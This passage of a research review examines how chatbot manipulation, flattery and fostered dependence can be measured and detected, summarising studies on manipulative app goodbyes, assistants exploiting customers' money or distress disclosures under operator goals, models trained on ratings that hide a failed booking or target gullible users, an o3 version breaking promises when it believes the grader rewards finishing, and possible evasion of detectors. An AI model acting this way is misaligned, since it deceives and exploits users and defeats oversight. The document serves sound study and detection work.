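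Two of the chatbot taxonomies include encouraged dependence. Kaffee and colleagues call it reinforcing isolation, which means presenting the AI as better than human alternatives. Yue and colleagues call it dependency and include drawn-out conversations in which the assistant holds back a concrete solution. Dependency scores averaged between 2 and 3 out of 10 in their tests. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the score fell by 1.41 points when the researchers told the model to respect the user's autonomy and rose by 0.70 when they told it to pursue aims such as keeping the user talking.

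Yue and colleagues also report that users resisted less when dependency scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.73. This is weak evidence about people because GPT-4o played the users. The researchers had told it to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted a weakness, which partly built the effect in. The same judge also scored both the manipulation and the resistance.

*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) used three language models to apply the INTIMA labels to conversations in which users disclosed personal matters. The models rated each behaviour low, medium or high, and gave three different ratings in only 1.57% of cases, compared with about 22% if they had chosen at random. Language models can therefore apply such labels fairly consistently, although they would also agree often if they mostly chose "low", and they could share the same mistakes.

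### What a closed label set does with these replies

The classifier in *KInITVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), which did best in the competition's technique task, gives a text 23 scores, one for each label. It then reports the labels whose scores reach a threshold. If *p*ₖ(*x*) is the score of text *x* for label *k*, and *t* is the threshold, the output is

*S*(*x*) = {*k* : *p*ₖ(*x*) ≥ *t*}, where *k* runs from 1 to 23.

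This formula cannot produce the label "discouraging outside advice". If every score for the union reply is below the threshold, the set is empty and the reply looks clean. If one score is high enough, the operator gets a wrong label, perhaps "casting doubt". Lowering the threshold produces more wrong labels, and raising it produces more empty sets. The KInITVeraAI team used one threshold for languages in the training data and another for new ones, but both select from the same 23 labels. GATE Cloud's *Multilingual Persuasion Technique Classifier*, a public service, has the same limit.

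A wrong label can be worse than none because it directs the reviewer to the wrong problem. For example, a chatbot might excuse a user for walking out of a wedding and add, "You're not alone in feeling this way." A classifier could label this standard reassurance an appeal to popularity. The reviewer would then check whether many people feel that way, find that they do, and approve the reply without considering whether it should have excused the user.

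The human annotators' guidelines included a category called "Other" for persuasive passages that fit none of the 23 techniques, but the competition did not ask programs to predict it. Including it would probably not have helped much with chatbot replies, since a classifier would have learned what annotators had labeled "Other" in news articles.

Asking only whether a text contains persuasion does not avoid the problem either. Jose and Greenstadt (2025), in *LLMs for Detection and Classification of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Parliamentary Debates*, prompted OpenAI models to detect persuasion in five languages. The F1 was 62% to 83% for this task and 29% to 44% for naming the techniques. But "persuasion" meant any of the 25 techniques on the longer list, so a correct answer for the union reply could still be "no". With a prompted model, however, an operator can add a definition of dependence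 to the instructions without retraining the model.

### Why a warm tone misleads a detector

Five of the 23 news propaganda techniques attack someone's reputation. Straw man and whataboutism attack an opponent's position, and appeal to fear alarms the reader. Loaded language and name calling, the most common labels, can be positive, but the examples tend to be hostile. A classifier trained on these examples has had little training that would lead it to flag thanks, comfort or affection.

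The experiments with goodbyes show why this matters. The first column of numbers comes from the conversations with Jessie. The second comes from a separate study, in which 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they were to stop using the app. The neutral farewell in that study was plainer.

| Reply to a goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
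|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70 |

The mildest reply kept people talking the most, and it did not significantly increase their intention to stop using the app. A detector of hostile or desperate wording would rank it near the bottom. Complaints might not reveal it either, because participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell but were no more inclined to criticise the app publicly.

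### Where support ends and manipulation begins

An operator would be wrong to treat warmth itself as a warning sign, because comfort is sometimes what the user needs. Someone whose dog has just died may not want a list of next steps. Encouragement is also common in ordinary replies about mental health. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI companions eased loneliness, largely because users felt heard. Kran and colleagues treat human-like behaviour as a dark pattern, but acknowledge that it can help people open up and feel less alone.

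The ELEPHANT results also call for caution. Cheng and colleagues say they do not treat the human answers as correct, and some of those answers are very blunt. One person who described a lying boyfriend was told, "End it." The gap between 76% and 22% could mean that models validate too much, that strangers online validate too little, or both. Cheng and colleagues also cite evidence that people are more likely to follow polite advice, so an indirect reply may sometimes do more good than a blunt one.

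However, users' satisfaction with a chatbot's support does not show that it is good for them. In the conflict experiments, people preferred the model that left them less willing to reconcile. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) notes that companies often optimise consumer chatbots for warmth and rapport, which overlap with what ELEPHANT measures. Training that rewards users' approval may therefore strengthen both helpful and harmful support.

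Some tests don't require anyone to decide how much warmth is too much. The current version of ELEPHANT checks whether a model sides with the user in a moral conflict, whichever side the user is on. If two flatmates separately ask who should pay for a broken window and the assistant tells each that the other should, its judgements are inconsistent, whatever its tone. This test catches only one kind of excess.

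Another test, drawn from the goodbye studies, is whether the reply respects what the user is trying to do. Jessie's ordinary farewell was warm ("I hope you have a calm and peaceful day"), and most people left soon after it. The sixth app in the audit, a wellness companion called Flourish, used no manipulative tactics in 200 goodbyes. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, those who got the "one more thing" reply stayed longer but did not enjoy the prospect of continuing any more than those who got an ordinary farewell, so the reply is hard to defend as simply better company. A pharmacist's assistant that says "before you go, don't take these with ibuprofen" uses almost the same opening but gives the user the information instead of holding it back.

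A chatbot can also be warm while encouraging the user to see other people. In one INTIMA prompt, a user feels that only the chatbot understands them. Claude answered that this meant a lot to it, then gently encouraged the user to nurture human relationships. o3-mini replied that it was always ready to listen, but that the user also deserved support from the people around them. Kaffee and colleagues mark both kinds of passage in the same reply, which is more informative than a single score for manipulation. "I'm here whenever you need me" may be kind to someone awake at three in the morning, but it means something different after the assistant has talked them out of calling a friend.

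## Replies addressed to one person

Annotators could label news articles without knowing who would read them, but a chatbot reply has one reader, who has often just disclosed something personal. Suppose a shop's assistant writes to a customer about a laptop:

> "With our payment plan, you wouldn't have to find the money this month."

This reply solves a practical problem for a customer who has already decided to buy the laptop and gets paid next week. But if the customer is behind on the rent and has asked whether to buy a laptop at all, the same reply treats being short of money as a reason to spend it.

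As in the magnesium example, a detector can distinguish the two cases only if it reads the user's message as well as the reply. How much the message helps depends on how often assistants use what users disclose and whether the reply itself reveals what the user disclosed.

### An experiment with matched customers

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied both questions. They wrote 540 scenarios about everyday decisions in 12 areas, including health, travel and insurance. In each scenario, a customer of a fictional company chooses between two options. An airline customer, for example, can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher.

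Before giving a model any goal, the researchers asked it 20 times which option it would choose. They kept the decision for that model only if at least 12 answers were clear and at least 80% of the clear answers agreed. Of 8,100 cases, 7,745 met both criteria. The researchers then made the other option the operator's goal. For example, if a model reliably recommends a refund but switches to a voucher once the operator wants to promote vouchers, the goal almost certainly caused the change.

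The customers' messages came in four pairs, and the two messages in each pair differed by one sentence. In one pair, one customer said money was extremely tight and the other said it was not an issue. The other pairs contrasted anxiety with calm, not knowing the subject with knowing it, and having nobody to talk to with having family and friends. The assistant's standing instructions came in five versions: one without a goal, one with a plain goal, and three that each added one element to the plain goal, either company approval, a reward for success or a demand for secrecy.

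Each of 15 models wrote two replies for every combination. That makes 2 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 80 replies per decision, and 80 × 7,745 = 619,600 replies in total.

Two language models then labelled every reply. A reply *pushes* if it steers the customer towards the operator's goal. It *exploits* if at least one sentence uses what the customer disclosed as a reason, or as pressure, to take the option the operator wants, decide now or stop asking other people. Sympathy doesn't count, and neither does using the disclosure to argue against the goal. One assistant told the airline customer, "Considering how tight things are right now, I'd strongly suggest" the voucher. This reply exploits because it uses the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher, although the refund was worth $270 more.

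The two judges agreed well about pushing (0.85) but less well about exploitation (0.60). Two people who labelled 300 replies showed the same pattern (0.90 and 0.69). On the 252 replies where these two people agreed, the judges' shared label matched theirs 96% of the time. The labels are therefore reliable for clear cases, but borderline cases were hard for both the judges and the people.

### Did the assistants target vulnerable customers?

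An assistant with a sales goal may exploit anything a customer mentions, including good news. "Since money isn't an issue, why not go premium?" uses a disclosure too. To find out whether models target vulnerability in particular, Jiang and colleagues used a difference-in-differences, which compares two changes. Here is an example with invented exploitation rates:

| Customer's sentence | No goal | With a goal | Rise |
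|---|---|---|---|
| Money is tight | 4% | 24% | 20 points |
| Money is not an issue | 3% | 13% | 10 points |

The targeting effect is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. If *e* is the exploitation rate, the formula is

τ = (*e*[goal, vulnerable] − *e*[no goal, vulnerable]) − (*e*[goal, control] − *e*[no goal, control]).

Using only the first row would give 20 points and mistake general pushiness for targeting. The subtraction also accounts for the fact that a shortage of money can be a good reason to choose the cheaper option. When it is, the model should often give the same customer that reason even when it has no goal, so the formula would remove it.

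Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the operator's goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, never did so in more than 2.1% of replies. Across the nine open-source models, the share of replies that pushed the goal rose from 13.9% without a goal in the instructions to 54.1% with a plain goal, and to 69.3% when the instructions offered a reward. The three Gemini models pushed a plain goal in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies.

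Twelve models used distress or money trouble to support the goal. The table shows the targeting effect for the open-source models with a plain goal and the most common tactic in the exploiting sentences. The examples come from Gemini models and GPT-4.1-mini.

| Customer's disclosure | Targeting effect | Dominant tactic | What one assistant pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | +6.7 points | Promising emotional relief (69–70% of sentences) | Sleeping off a head injury at home instead of going to the emergency room |
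| Money trouble | +10.4 points | Presenting the cost as a saving or an investment (72–77%) | Stopping a ten-day course of antibiotics on day four |
| Little knowledge | −3.4 points | Flattery, and appeals to authority or to what others do | Buying a used car without an independent inspection |
| Nobody to ask | 0.0 points | Offering to be the one to rely on (44–46%) | Subscribing to tech support for $30 a month |

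A language model sorted 50,000 exploiting sentences into seven tactics, and a second model's labels agreed moderately well with the first model's (0.67). Of the dominant tactics, only appeals to authority and appeals to what others do have an obvious label in the news taxonomies.

Assistants may still have exploited the customers in the last two rows. A targeting effect of zero means that the goal raised exploitation about equally for customers with and without someone to ask. The effect for little knowledge may be negative because confident customers are easy to exploit. For example, an assistant can tell someone who knows about cars that they hardly need an inspection.

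The effects of distress and money trouble also depended on the operator's goal. When the operator wanted to sell a costlier or faster option, distress raised exploitation by 14.5 points and money trouble by 5.7. When the goal was to make the customer skip a protective step, money trouble raised it by 12.7 points and distress by only 1.7. This may be because an anxious person will sometimes pay for relief, while a person short of money can save some by skipping a check.

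Disclosure can also protect a customer. GPT-5.4-mini pushed a plain goal in 31.3% of replies, but its targeting effect for money trouble was −6.7 points. It advised one customer who was short of money not to pay the $120 seat fee it was supposed to sell.

### Three detection tasks

An outside auditor usually sees the conversation but not the standing instructions. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained detectors for three tasks an auditor might need:

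| Task | Weighted word counts | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Find exploitative pushes among all replies | 83% / 85% | 94% / 95% |
| Separate exploitative pushes from other pushes | 67% / 68% | 90% / 92% |
| Tell whether a push comes from an operator's goal | 86% / 84% | 89% / 86% |

The figures are AUROC, first for the nine open-source models that supplied the training replies and then for six closed models that were not used in training. Both detectors take the message and the reply as input. DeBERTa is a pretrained language model similar to RoBERTa. All the training replies came from assistants with a plain goal, and the test decisions did not appear in the training data.

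Counting words works fairly well for the first and third tasks because sales talk has a recognisable vocabulary. It does much worse on the second task, where every reply is a sales pitch and the detector has to recognise how the reply uses the disclosure.

On this second task, DeBERTa was right 79.3% of the time from the reply alone and 83.0% of the time with the customer's message as well. Guessing would give 50%, because the researchers balanced the two classes within every combination of decision, disclosure, model and side of the pair. A detector that read only the customer's message scored exactly 50%, so DeBERTa could not have succeeded just by learning which customers assistants tend to exploit.

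Zero-shot judges averaged at most 62%. Three small open models averaged 52% to 53%, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash reached about 62% on a narrower test containing only replies written with a plain goal. Part of the gap between these judges and the fine-tuned detectors may come from how the researchers made the labels. The labelling models scored each reply sentence by sentence, but the zero-shot judges answered one question about the whole reply. The fine-tuned detectors also had thousands of examples of what the labelling models counted as exploitation. Even so, an operator who just asks a language model whether a reply exploits the customer should not expect a dependable answer.

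The detector can probably do so well without seeing the customer's message because replies often repeat what the customer disclosed, as in "since money is tight". But stock phrases were only a small part of the signal. When the researchers had a model paraphrase the replies without the most predictive phrases, such as "since you" and "given your", AUROC fell by only 3.2 points.

### The swap test

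To isolate the effect of the reader, Jiang and colleagues took replies that pushed a goal and, without changing them, replaced the disclosed sentence in the customer's message with its opposite. Both judges then labeled each new pair. For example, a reply that recommended the voucher because money was tight would now answer a customer who had said money was not an issue. Such a reply no longer uses anything the customer disclosed, so its label can change from exploitative to not exploitative.

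The test had 4,810 message-reply pairs, and 4,226 of them belonged to replies whose label flipped. This is how often DeBERTa was right about those pairs:

| What the detector read | All flipped labels | Natural swaps only |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Message | 59.1% | 48.8% |
| Both | 96.1% | 93.7% |

The score in the first row is 50% because each flipped reply appears twice, with opposite labels, so a detector that reads only the reply is right once and wrong once. More training data or a better model could not change this, and a news-trained detector would have the same limit.

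The 96.1% calls for more caution because swapping often produced strange conversations, such as sympathy about a tight budget for someone who had just said that money was no problem. The judges considered only 14.3% of the swapped pairs natural, compared with 40.0% of the originals. A detector might do well just by checking whether the reply fits the message, without recognising exploitation. The 93.7% on natural swaps makes this less likely, though a pair that seems natural can still contain a small mismatch. The result also depends on one model, since RoBERTa trained unstably on this test and reached only 64% to 74%.

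Giving DeBERTa the message improved its accuracy by only 3.7 points in the ordinary test. The message matters most when the same reply could plausibly go to either customer, as in almost all of the swap test's cases. An operator's logs would presumably contain fewer such cases.

### Where the detectors fail

The detectors performed worse on vulnerabilities absent from their training data. When Jiang and colleagues trained on three of the disclosures and tested on the fourth, AUROC was 73.0%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained on the same number of replies covering all four. AUROC fell by 6.2 points even when the disclosures were familiar and only the wording was new. Leaving out a whole family of models lowered it by only 1.4 points in a similar comparison. The drop on new vulnerabilities is a serious weakness because real customers also mention bereavement, addiction or an expiring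 visa, and a chatbot may respond to each with a different tactic.

The detectors also missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable. For customers short of money, DeBERTa missed 28.6% of exploitative pushes by the open-source models and 30.4% of those by the closed ones. For customers who said that money was not an issue, it missed 10.4% and 3.3%. The gap was in the same direction for all four disclosures. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and pressuring replies share too many words. "I know money is tight, so take your time" and "I know money is tight, so lock in this price today" begin the same way, and an assistant has little reason to say either to someone who is well off. They recommend a lower threshold or human review for replies to customers who disclose distress or money worries.

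False alarms would be a problem too. In a more realistic mix of replies, 9.1% were exploitative pushes. The best detector found 67% of them, and 65% of its flags were correct. With the same error rates, about 16% of its flags would be correct if only 1% of replies were exploitative.

Performance on attribution, the third task, falls close to chance (an AUROC of 53%) on unfamiliar models when the operator has the assistant conceal its goal. Training on examples of concealed goals raises the AUROC to 84%.

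All the conversations were synthetic, in English, and limited to one message, one reply and two options. The operator's goal always opposed the model's preference, so the study cannot show what happens when a company wants to sell something the model would have recommended anyway. The researchers measured what the assistants wrote but not whether customers followed the advice.

### When the important fact came up earlier

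A reply may be unsuitable because of a fact that is not in the user's latest message. Research on the safety of advice shows how much this can matter, but it does not measure manipulation, since an assistant can give dangerous advice by mistake.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice about health and money. Another language model rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a particular person whose profile a professional had written. For highly vulnerable people, the average rating of the same answers fell from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). For people with few vulnerabilities, it stayed the same or rose slightly, so the rating model did not become stricter every time it read a profile. The researchers did not check its ratings against experts' ratings.

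They then tested whether users could solve the problem by saying more about themselves. When the question included up to five personal facts, the rating for highly vulnerable people rose to almost 4, still about a point below the generic rating. Professionals and ordinary users largely agreed on which facts to include, so the remaining gap is probably not due to users choosing the wrong ones.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same kind of rating to real conversations. People in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated their ChatGPT histories, which included 5,657 health conversations where the user had revealed something relevant in an earlier conversation. A model judge scored these with and without a profile built from the earlier conversations. About a quarter of those rated low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it, while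 only 6% to 10% of the high-risk ones became low-risk.

Ratings of fitness advice changed the most. The share rated high-risk rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in every country, because a fasting plan or heavy lifting may suit a healthy adult but endanger someone with an ulcer or recent surgery. Someone who read only the reply would have little reason to suspect a risk.

These results support giving a detector the user's history, but Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that this means reading and keeping more personal information. They suggest using profiles that stay on the user's device or expire. The same profile could also help an unscrupulous operator work out which pressure a customer is least able to resist.

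### Tactics that develop over several turns

Some manipulation is visible only across several exchanges. An assistant might send three messages that could each pass as support, agreeing with a user's doubts about a friend on Monday, offering to listen on Tuesday, and mentioning on Wednesday that the friend never seems to understand.

Yue and colleagues simulated four-turn conversations in which vagueness and reframing of the problem were most common early on. False facts and invented authority peaked in the middle, and dependency and emotional blackmail came mainly towards the end. If real conversations follow a similar order, a one-turn experiment would underestimate how often assistants encourage dependence. But because the users were simulated, the order may partly reflect how models generate such conversations.

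*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at 14 human-like behaviours, such as validation and claims about feelings, in five-turn conversations with four older models. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first reply, so a test of opening replies alone would miss them. This does not prove that the behaviours build up, because a rare behaviour that was equally likely in all five replies would still make about 80% of its first appearances after the first one. Stronger evidence of a build-up is that these behaviours were more likely in a reply when the previous reply contained one.

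Harm can also accumulate from replies that seem kind. A user in a manic episode might describe a business idea that the chatbot calls exciting. Some turns later, the user might have stopped sleeping and be planning to remortgage the house, with the chatbot still encouraging them. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested nine chatbots in 810 conversations with simulated users who had vulnerabilities such as mania, depression or psychosis. The chatbots' concerning behaviour increased over the turns, most steeply for mania and psychosis. Simulated users without a mental health vulnerability got less concerning replies even when they sought the same things, such as reassurance or closeness.

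Part of the increase came from the experiment's design, because the model playing the user was trying to provoke a failure. In a more informative second experiment, the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower for concern on a ten-point scale. The effect is small, but it suggests that catching one concerning reply early can improve the ones that follow.

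Real conversations can be far longer than these tests. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) analyses 202 conversations between five German speakers and four chatbot services. The median length was about 36 exchanges, and the longest conversation had 507. One of the paper's categories of manipulation is the gradual erosion of boundaries, which by definition takes several turns. The detectors that Jiang and colleagues trained can process at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a conversation of 36 exchanges would fit only if each exchange averaged no more than about 14 tokens.

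Long conversations also make detectors easy to overrate, because neighbouring turns resemble each other. If the correlation between neighbouring turns is ρ and fades steadily with distance, *n* turns carry roughly as much information about an average as

*n*(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent turns. With ρ = 0.5, a conversation of 36 exchanges counts as only 12. The German collection has 11,639 exchanges but just five users, so even a very precise-looking result from it might not hold for a sixth person.

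People also find the judgement hard, even with more context. When five annotators read whole conversations from a reality show for *SELF-PERCEPT*, their agreement about manipulation was only 0.43. Users in the middle of a conversation notice even less. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that mixed scripted manipulation with ordinary help. They could flag suspicious replies, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Participants flagged sycophantic replies 4% of the time and followed the accompanying recommendations 77% of the time.

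A detector that checked each turn and immediately warned users reduced the share of manipulative recommendations they followed from 71.7% to 53.7%. Three other versions, which briefed people beforehand or made them write a response, had no significant effect. Each version was tested on only about 30 users, so the differences between them are uncertain.

Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an early version of their warning tool. The participants read the tags on individual messages but rarely used a panel that tracked tactics across the whole conversation, because it contained too much information. The researchers kept the tags and replaced the panel with a short summary.

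## A known author whose incentives come from training and deployment

Outlet labels, such as those in QProp, are useful because some outlets publish mostly propaganda, but a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the outlets instead of propaganda. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) describes an older corpus with just 11 sources, on which a classifier did well only with sources it had seen in training.

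Knowing which model wrote a chatbot's reply doesn't show whether the reply is fair or manipulative, because the same model writes both kinds. But that knowledge is very useful to someone studying many of the model's replies, who can investigate how often the model manipulates and what would change that.

### Can a model have a deliberate aim?

Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues define propaganda as the Institute for Propaganda Analysis did in 1938, as opinion or action "deliberately designed to influence" people towards predetermined ends. Some definitions of manipulation also require intent. One could therefore argue that a chatbot produces neither:

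1. Propaganda and manipulation require a deliberate aim.
2. Only something with a mind can have a deliberate aim.
3. A language model has no mind.
4. Therefore, a language model's reply cannot in itself be propaganda or manipulation.

The first premise is safer for propaganda than for manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews several definitions of manipulation. One requires an intention to influence someone covertly. Another requires only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it, which would cover a salesman who says whatever works. A third, written for language models, leaves out intent.

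The second premise depends on what "aim" means. Carroll and colleagues count a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. This makes no claim about consciousness. One version they discuss has four conditions, which the savings assistant from the first section meets to different degrees:

| Condition for intending a result | The savings assistant |
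|---|---|
| It could have acted differently | Yes, since the same prompt can also produce a reply that recommends an adviser |
| It can observe whether the result happens | Sometimes, for example if the user reports making the transfer |
| It foresees that its action will cause the result | Unclear, since a model that can predict a reply's effect may not have used that prediction to write it |
| The result benefits it | Only if serving the goal in its instructions counts as a benefit |

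The last two conditions are hard to check because a language model has no readable list of its predictions and goals. But they concern how the model works, which experiments can investigate. If the second premise is false, the argument fails whether or not models have minds.

Even if the argument succeeded, people could still be responsible for what the model writes. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that a court could look to the intentions of the designers, the product or the user, or ask only whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. The intention is obvious when an operator tells a savings assistant to keep users away from advisers, but the case is harder when the model picked up that habit in training without anyone planning it. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) uses intent to separate purposeful from incidental manipulation. The habit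 might count as incidental, although its effect on the user would be the same.

Intent is also hard to label in news. In *Propainsight* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2024), professional annotators read 79 articles and summed up the purpose of each in one sentence. Only one person did each task, so nobody knows whether a second reader would have inferred the same purpose. The researchers then scored models' sentences on their similarity to the annotators'. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.87 without an example and 0.88 with one, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.84. These scores may mean that intent is easy to infer, or that the measure scores any sensible sentence about the article highly.

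For another 1,090 articles, the researchers had a model choose a perspective and an intent before writing the article to fit them, so they knew the intended purpose from the start. This is closer to the position of an operator, who can read the instructions behind the savings reply. Someone who saw only the reply might reasonably write that its purpose was "to help the user decide".

### How rewarding approval can produce flattery

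One can ask what a model's training rewarded instead of what the model intends. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the system's reward in training. They recommend finding such incentives by drawing the causal path from the system's action to its reward. If users' ratings supply the reward, the path runs from the reply through the user's mood and beliefs to the rating, so a reply can earn reward by cheering up the user or hiding a mistake. If the reward instead comes from a program that checks the reply against the fund's fee schedule, the user's mood is not on the path and flattery does not increase the reward.

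Take the user who asked whether to remortgage a house to open a café. Training on users' approval could produce flattery like this:

1. The model writes many replies to people with such plans. By chance, some contain more praise than others.
2. Users rate the replies. Praise feels good immediately, while the café's first annual accounts are a year away, so the replies with more praise get more thumbs-up.
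3. Training makes the model more likely to write replies like those. This reinforces the praise along with any good advice they contain.
4. The updated model writes the next batch, which contains more praise on average. Some replies go further still, and the cycle repeats.

Nobody has to want flattery for this to happen. Developers can counteract it with a second reward signal that measures the quality of the advice. Suppose the total reward is

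(1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × approval,

where *w* is the weight on approval. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply earns more as long as *w* is below one third. At *w* = 0.2 it wins by 0.74 to 0.66, but at *w* = 0.5 it loses by 0.65 to 0.75. A modest change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply training favours, even though neither reply has changed.

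An incentive to manipulate does not guarantee that a model will do so, because training may be too short or the model may never try manipulation during training. A model can also manipulate without an incentive, for instance by imitating manipulative writing from the internet.

### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small, safety-trained Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

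| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user is tempted by something harmful, such as drug use | Support for doing it | Encourage it |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or steer the user away from booking |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the negative consequences |
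| A user asks a political question | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The researchers then made the first setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving the others appropriate advice. In most of these experiments, the vulnerable users' profiles contained hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared without such hints.

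Such a model would be difficult to catch by sampling its replies. If 2% of users were vulnerable, an auditor who read conversations with 100 randomly chosen users would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of seeing none from the vulnerable group. The model trained with that share of vulnerable users also scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage the trip instead, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A propaganda detector would have little reason to flag that question, which a friend might ask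 sincerely. It is manipulative here because the assistant is hiding a failed booking.

The researchers chose settings where harmful replies would earn approval, so the experiment cannot show how often real users reward them. It also used small models, though the result held for several, including one with 27 billion parameters. It does show that ordinary training on ratings can lead a model to find and exploit a small group of users without anyone telling it to.

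### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Something similar seems to have happened with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. In the café example, this would be like raising *w* above one third. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

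OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway, partly because the small group of users who had tried it liked it. Users' approval had helped cause the sycophancy, so it was a poor way to check for sycophancy. An operator who used thumbs-down ratings to decide which replies a detector should flag would make the same mistake.

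The OpenAI episode does not prove that the ratings caused the flattery, because several things had changed at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of ratings, but only with simulated users. Since the OpenAI episode involved real users, the two together make a fairly good case that ratings can cause flattery.

### Do models aim at the reward itself?

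Training a model on approval might give it a fixed habit of praising people, or might teach it to predict what its grader (the process that scores its output) rewards and to praise people only when praise seems likely to score well. The second possibility, called reward-seeking, is more worrying for anyone testing the model, because the model might behave well only when it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour.

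Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and forum threads, because a capable model might recognise a test if the prompt simply stated the grader's preference. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences.

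Each copy then got a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. To finish the task, it had to break the promise. The researchers ran the test on two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
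|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the documents about finishing the task did not make it less honest. The belief that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behaviour.

The researchers found the same trend for harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the late version sided with the grader more than the early one did, whether the documents set the grader against users, company leaders or EU law. The two versions differed much less when the documents set two of the other parties against each other. This suggests that the late version had not just become more suggestible.

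These results bear on the argument about intent because the late version's behaviour depended on what it believed would earn reward, which is roughly what the last two conditions in the savings table describe. In that functional sense, a trained model can apparently act with an aim.

The evidence about chatbots is much weaker. The study covers one training run, mostly short programming tasks, and versions of o3 without safety training. Højmark and colleagues note that in ordinary chat a model might rely on simple habits of pleasing users, and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. But they also count a monitor used after release as a possible grader. If a chatbot sought reward in conversation and knew about a propaganda detector, it might avoid the wording the detector flags and keep steering the user by other means.

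### Goals set by the operator

A training incentive can affect a model wherever people use it. An operator can also give a model a goal by adding one sentence to its system prompt, and remove the goal by deleting that sentence.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured how much such a goal affects what people choose. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book from a real catalogue. A random fifth of the books were marked as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search page, and the others talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

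| How participants chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first but no persuasion | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

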